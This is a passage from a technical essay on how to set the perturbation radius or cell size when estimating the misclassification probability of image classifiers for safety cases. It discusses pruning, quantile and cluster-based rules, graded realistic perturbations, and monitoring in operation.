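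For images, the larger radii raise two problems. First, each ball adds a different amount of noise, so the estimated pmi mixes results from mild and severe tests. A classifier may appear worse on an unusual image only because that image has a larger ball. Second, the label may change inside a large ball. The average nearest-neighbour distance in CIFAR-10 is 0.479, which would give a typical radius of about 0.24, but people misread some CIFAR-10 images after changes of less than half that radius.

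The analyst could cap the radius at a distance within which people agree that labels stay the same. But if the cap is below the global r, every example gets the same radius, and the per-example rule has no advantage over a single radius. For CIFAR-10, that happens with any cap below 0.106. The rule is more useful where a few close pairs make r very small. In the German traffic sign data, where r is 0.035, a cap of 0.05 would leave the signs closest to another class with a radius of about 0.035, while signs farther away could use 0.05.

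### Removing or setting aside the closest examples

Another approach is to choose the radius first and remove the examples that conflict with it. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019) calls this adversarial pruning. The method draws a graph with a point for each example and a line between any two differently labelled examples no more than 2r apart. It then removes as few points as possible to eliminate all the lines. For instance, if one green example is within 2r of five red ones, removing the green one resolves all five conflicts.

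With two classes, a standard matching algorithm finds the smallest set of examples to remove so that the rest meet the distance requirement. Its running time is proportional to the number of pairs that violate the requirement times the square root of the number of examples. With three or more classes, the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. A simple greedy method also produces a set that meets the requirement, and it removes at most twice as many examples as necessary.

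In the made-up dataset, a required distance of 0.20 means removing either Red 3 or Green 1. The two choices are equally good under pruning, but removing Red 3 raises D to 0.26, while removing Green 1 raises it to 0.40.

Yang and colleagues designed pruning for training. They apply it to classifiers that rely on nearby examples, such as nearest-neighbour methods and decision trees, and find that it consistently makes them more robust. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) studies when classifiers trained on pruned data approach the highest astuteness possible for their data. Improved robustness is a good reason to remove examples from a training set, but in a reliability assessment, removing difficult examples does not stop similar inputs from occurring.

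An assessor can still use the share of examples removed by pruning to measure how often a proposed radius conflicts with the data. Counting the removed examples as errors, weighted by the operational profile, keeps them in the estimate.

Pruning also requires a distance measure that separates near pairs from far ones. Yang and colleagues point out that L-infinity distance fails on yes-or-no features, because any two different records are exactly 1 apart. They first convert such features to continuous values, for example with principal component analysis, which re-expresses the data along its main directions of variation. An analyst who did this would also have to define the cells in the converted space.

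A quantile rule keeps all the examples but bases the radius on a low percentile of the nearest-neighbour distances instead of the minimum. For CIFAR-10, the 1st percentile would depend on the 500 training images closest to another class, so a single unusual pair would hardly affect it. If the classes touch, the minimum falls towards zero as the dataset grows, but the 1st percentile normally approaches a fixed distance, with 1% of inputs lying closer than that to another class.

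The drawback is that up to 1% of the examples have balls that may overlap with those of another class. If the profile is flat and the analyst counts all of these examples as errors, they add up to 0.01 to the pmi. A claim of one error in 100,000 would require a percentile so low that it covered less than one of the 50,000 images, so the analyst would have to use the minimum again. For demanding claims, it is better to give the closest examples their own smaller radii and use the percentile for the rest.

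### Clusters and local splitting

*DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) uses groups of examples to determine the regions. It starts with k-means, an algorithm that divides data into k clusters by assigning each point to the nearest cluster centre and recalculating the centres, repeating both steps until the assignments stop changing.

1. Set k to the number of labels and cluster all the labelled data, including the test set.
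2. Find every cluster that contains more than one label, and run k-means again inside it, with k set to the number of labels there.
3. Repeat until each cluster contains a single label. Record its centre and its radius, the distance from the centre to the farthest member.
4. Use a verifier to check whether the network gives the correct label throughout a region around the centre.

Gopinath and colleagues illustrate this with stars and circles on a plane. Ordinary k-means produces two mixed clusters, which are then split into three clusters of stars and two of circles. Regions in sparse or uniform areas can stay large, while those near a border become small. The method does not need a global D or a positive gap between the classes.

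Even when all the examples in a cluster share a label, the ball around them can contain points with other labels. K-means assigns each point to the nearest centre, so a ball that reaches the farthest member of a wide cluster can extend into a neighbouring cluster. Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge that labels may differ near the edges. Before using such a ball in a reliability model, an analyst should check its distance from the nearest example of another class. A cluster with only one example has a radius of zero, so the analyst needs another rule for setting its radius.

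DeepSafe can also check a region against one wrong label at a time. In tests on MNIST and an aircraft collision avoidance network, Gopinath and colleagues found some regions where the network was completely safe and others where they could rule out only particular wrong labels. This matters when some errors are worse than others. For a traffic light, proving that the network never labels red as green may be enough for a safety claim, even if it sometimes labels green as yellow.

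In *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, guidance on the University of York's website, Grese and Pasareanu recommend calculating a "verified radius" around each cluster's centre, within which the network's output stays the same. They suggest using these regions as run-time guards, so that a safety controller can check whether an input lies in a verified region. This is plausible for systems with a few inputs. For photographs, a guard would reject nearly every input, because most new images lie far outside the regions that verifiers can handle.

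The size of a cell in the reliability model should depend on the distance over which the correct answer stays constant. A verified radius is unsuitable for setting it because it measures how far the network's own answer stays constant. If an analyst shrank each cell until the network's answer was constant within it, and the network classified every centre correctly, the measured error rate would be zero in every cell.

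The analyst can also vary the cell size by splitting only the cells near a border. For example, if a vertical border crosses one column of a 16 by 16 grid with cells 0.0625 wide, splitting the border cells into quarters four times reduces their width to 0.0039. The grid then has 976 cells, compared with 65,536 for a uniform grid with cells of that width, and testing takes 39 seconds instead of 44 minutes.

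The difficulty is deciding which cells to split. Mixed labels identify few border cells when data are sparse, and splitting wherever the classifier gives more than one answer fails if it has missed a border entirely. A further safeguard is to split any cell that is wider than the distance from its data points to the nearest point of another class. Large empty cells need human labels at a few places inside them, which is practical because there are far fewer cells. As with the global rule, small features between the labelled points can still be missed.

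### Graded changes instead of a radius

A norm ball includes changes that a camera will never produce and excludes many realistic ones. Instead of using a radius, the tool in *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) applies realistic changes such as blur, brightness, contrast and zoom at levels from 0 to 5. It records the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly. Experts in the application choose the changes and the levels.

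The two kinds of test can cover very different inputs. The driving experiments change brightness by 20 to 100 levels out of 255, or L-infinity distances of about 0.08 to 0.39. A ball of radius 0.1 would contain only the smallest of these changes, and uniform sampling from that ball would almost never produce it.

Testing combinations of changes takes many classifier runs, because three changes at six levels each give 216 combinations. Arif and colleagues test the 91 combinations in which no more than two changes are active, then train a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict the other 125. Across five image and language tasks, this reduced the number of classifier runs by 60–80%, with an aggregate error below 7%. In the region where all three changes were at level 3 or above, the largest error was 0.109. The predictions are accurate enough to find weak spots but far too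 coarse to support a claim of one error in 100,000. To support that claim, the analyst would have to run the important combinations directly, on many more images.

The tool's summary score gives every combination equal weight. To estimate pmi, an analyst would weight each level by how often it occurs in use. Suppose 95% of images are sharp, 4% have mild blur and 1% have heavy blur, with error rates of 1%, 3% and 20%. The weighted error rate is 1.27%, while the plain average is 8%. Weighting by use replaces the assumption of uniform noise with frequencies that engineers can measure.

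Graded changes still require a check of the label, since enough blur makes any image unreadable. Arif and colleagues use Kernel Inception Distance, a statistical measure of how far a set of altered images departs from the originals. By inspection, they judge that driving images remain valid up to a value of about 0.06. But on CIFAR-10, two combinations of changes with the same value produced one recognisable image and one unrecognisable image. They conclude that setting the threshold requires expert judgement. A blurred photograph is still easier to judge than a distance in pixel space, and people can inspect each level of blur directly.

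### Updating the radius in operation

Dong and colleagues suggest that a dynamic assurance case, a safety argument that engineers update while the system is in use, could help monitor r. They say that a "significant" change should trigger a new partition, but they do not define "significant". A simple trigger is two points with different labels that are closer together than the cell width or, for balls, twice the radius.

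An input can break the limit only if it lies within that distance of another input, so the analyst can apply this trigger by calculating distances without labels and asking people to label only the close pairs. For CIFAR-10, the limit is 0.200, and few images are that close to another, so most would need no label for this purpose. Comparing one new image with 50,000 stored images takes about 150 million subtractions, which a computer can do in under a second.

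The choice of rule affects how much work an update requires. Suppose a new green image arrives at (0.24, 0.66) in the made-up dataset. It is 0.04 from Red 2, so D falls from 0.06 to 0.04. Under the global rule, the analyst must replace the 400 cells with at least 676 smaller ones and test them all. Under the per-example rule, only Red 2's radius changes, from 0.13 to 0.02, and the new image gets a radius of 0.02.

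Monitoring also provides direct evidence about rare conflicts. If 300,000 independent inputs arrive and none comes within the limit of a differently labelled stored image, the 95% upper bound on the chance of such a conflict is about one in 100,000. Consecutive video frames are not independent, so counting them all would make this bound too optimistic. Counting only the frame in which an object first comes into view, as Dong and colleagues do, would help. The analyst should also log every conflict, since a new partition hides it.

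### What a safety case must argue

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Here, the claim is that the classifier's pmi is below a required limit, with a stated level of confidence. Dong and colleagues derive the limit from an analysis of how component failures lead to accidents, and support the claim by arguing that each of the model's four steps is sound. They treat the modelling assumptions as side-claims that engineers must justify for each application. Four of these side-claims concern cell size.

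Engineers must show that a stable radius exists under the stated conditions of use. If these conditions include limits such as a minimum light level and only one object in view, the system also needs a way to detect when they are not met. The evidence should include human labels for images altered at the proposed radius. If the classes touch, as they may in the running example, engineers should drop the claim that r is positive and argue that the cells along the border add little error.

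The estimate of r must also be accurate enough to support the reliability claim. Evidence for this includes a list of the images removed, the minimum distance at several sample sizes, and the record of conflicts in operation. The published confidence bound does not account for uncertainty in r. For images, it reflects only the random choice of balls, so it can be very narrow even when the radius is wrong.

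The margin needs a better justification than being a convenient round number, such as expected growth in the data. Even so, r sets only an upper limit on the radius and does not determine which smaller value is appropriate. Zhao argues that the radius should be chosen case by case, based on the system's specification and the method used to decide correct answers. If a camera's noise changes pixel values by at most 3 brightness levels, a radius of 0.012 covers that noise, even if r is 0.106. Blur and changes in lighting need separate tests.

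Finally, engineers should report how the result changes when they halve or double the radius. For a grid, the error caused by border cells is roughly proportional to the cell width, so two estimates allow a correction:

$$\text{corrected pmi} \approx 2\,\text{pmi}(w/2) - \text{pmi}(w).$$

If the estimate is 0.0030 at width w and 0.0025 at half that width, the corrected value is 0.0020. The labels must come from the same reliable source at both widths, because the vote in empty cells hides more errors as the cells shrink.

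Doubling the width in the running example to 0.008 would also help settle the disagreement over its minimum distance. If any cell then contained both colours, D could not be 0.008026, the value Siedel and colleagues report. Finding no such cell would prove little, because a close pair can fall on opposite sides of a grid line.

The correction does not apply to images, because halving the radius changes how severe the test is. Doubling the published CIFAR-10 radius to 0.200 would make balls of different classes overlap, so the result would be useful only as a stress test. If the pmi is within the required limit at 0.05 but not at 0.100, the safety claim depends on showing that 0.05 covers the disturbances the system will encounter.
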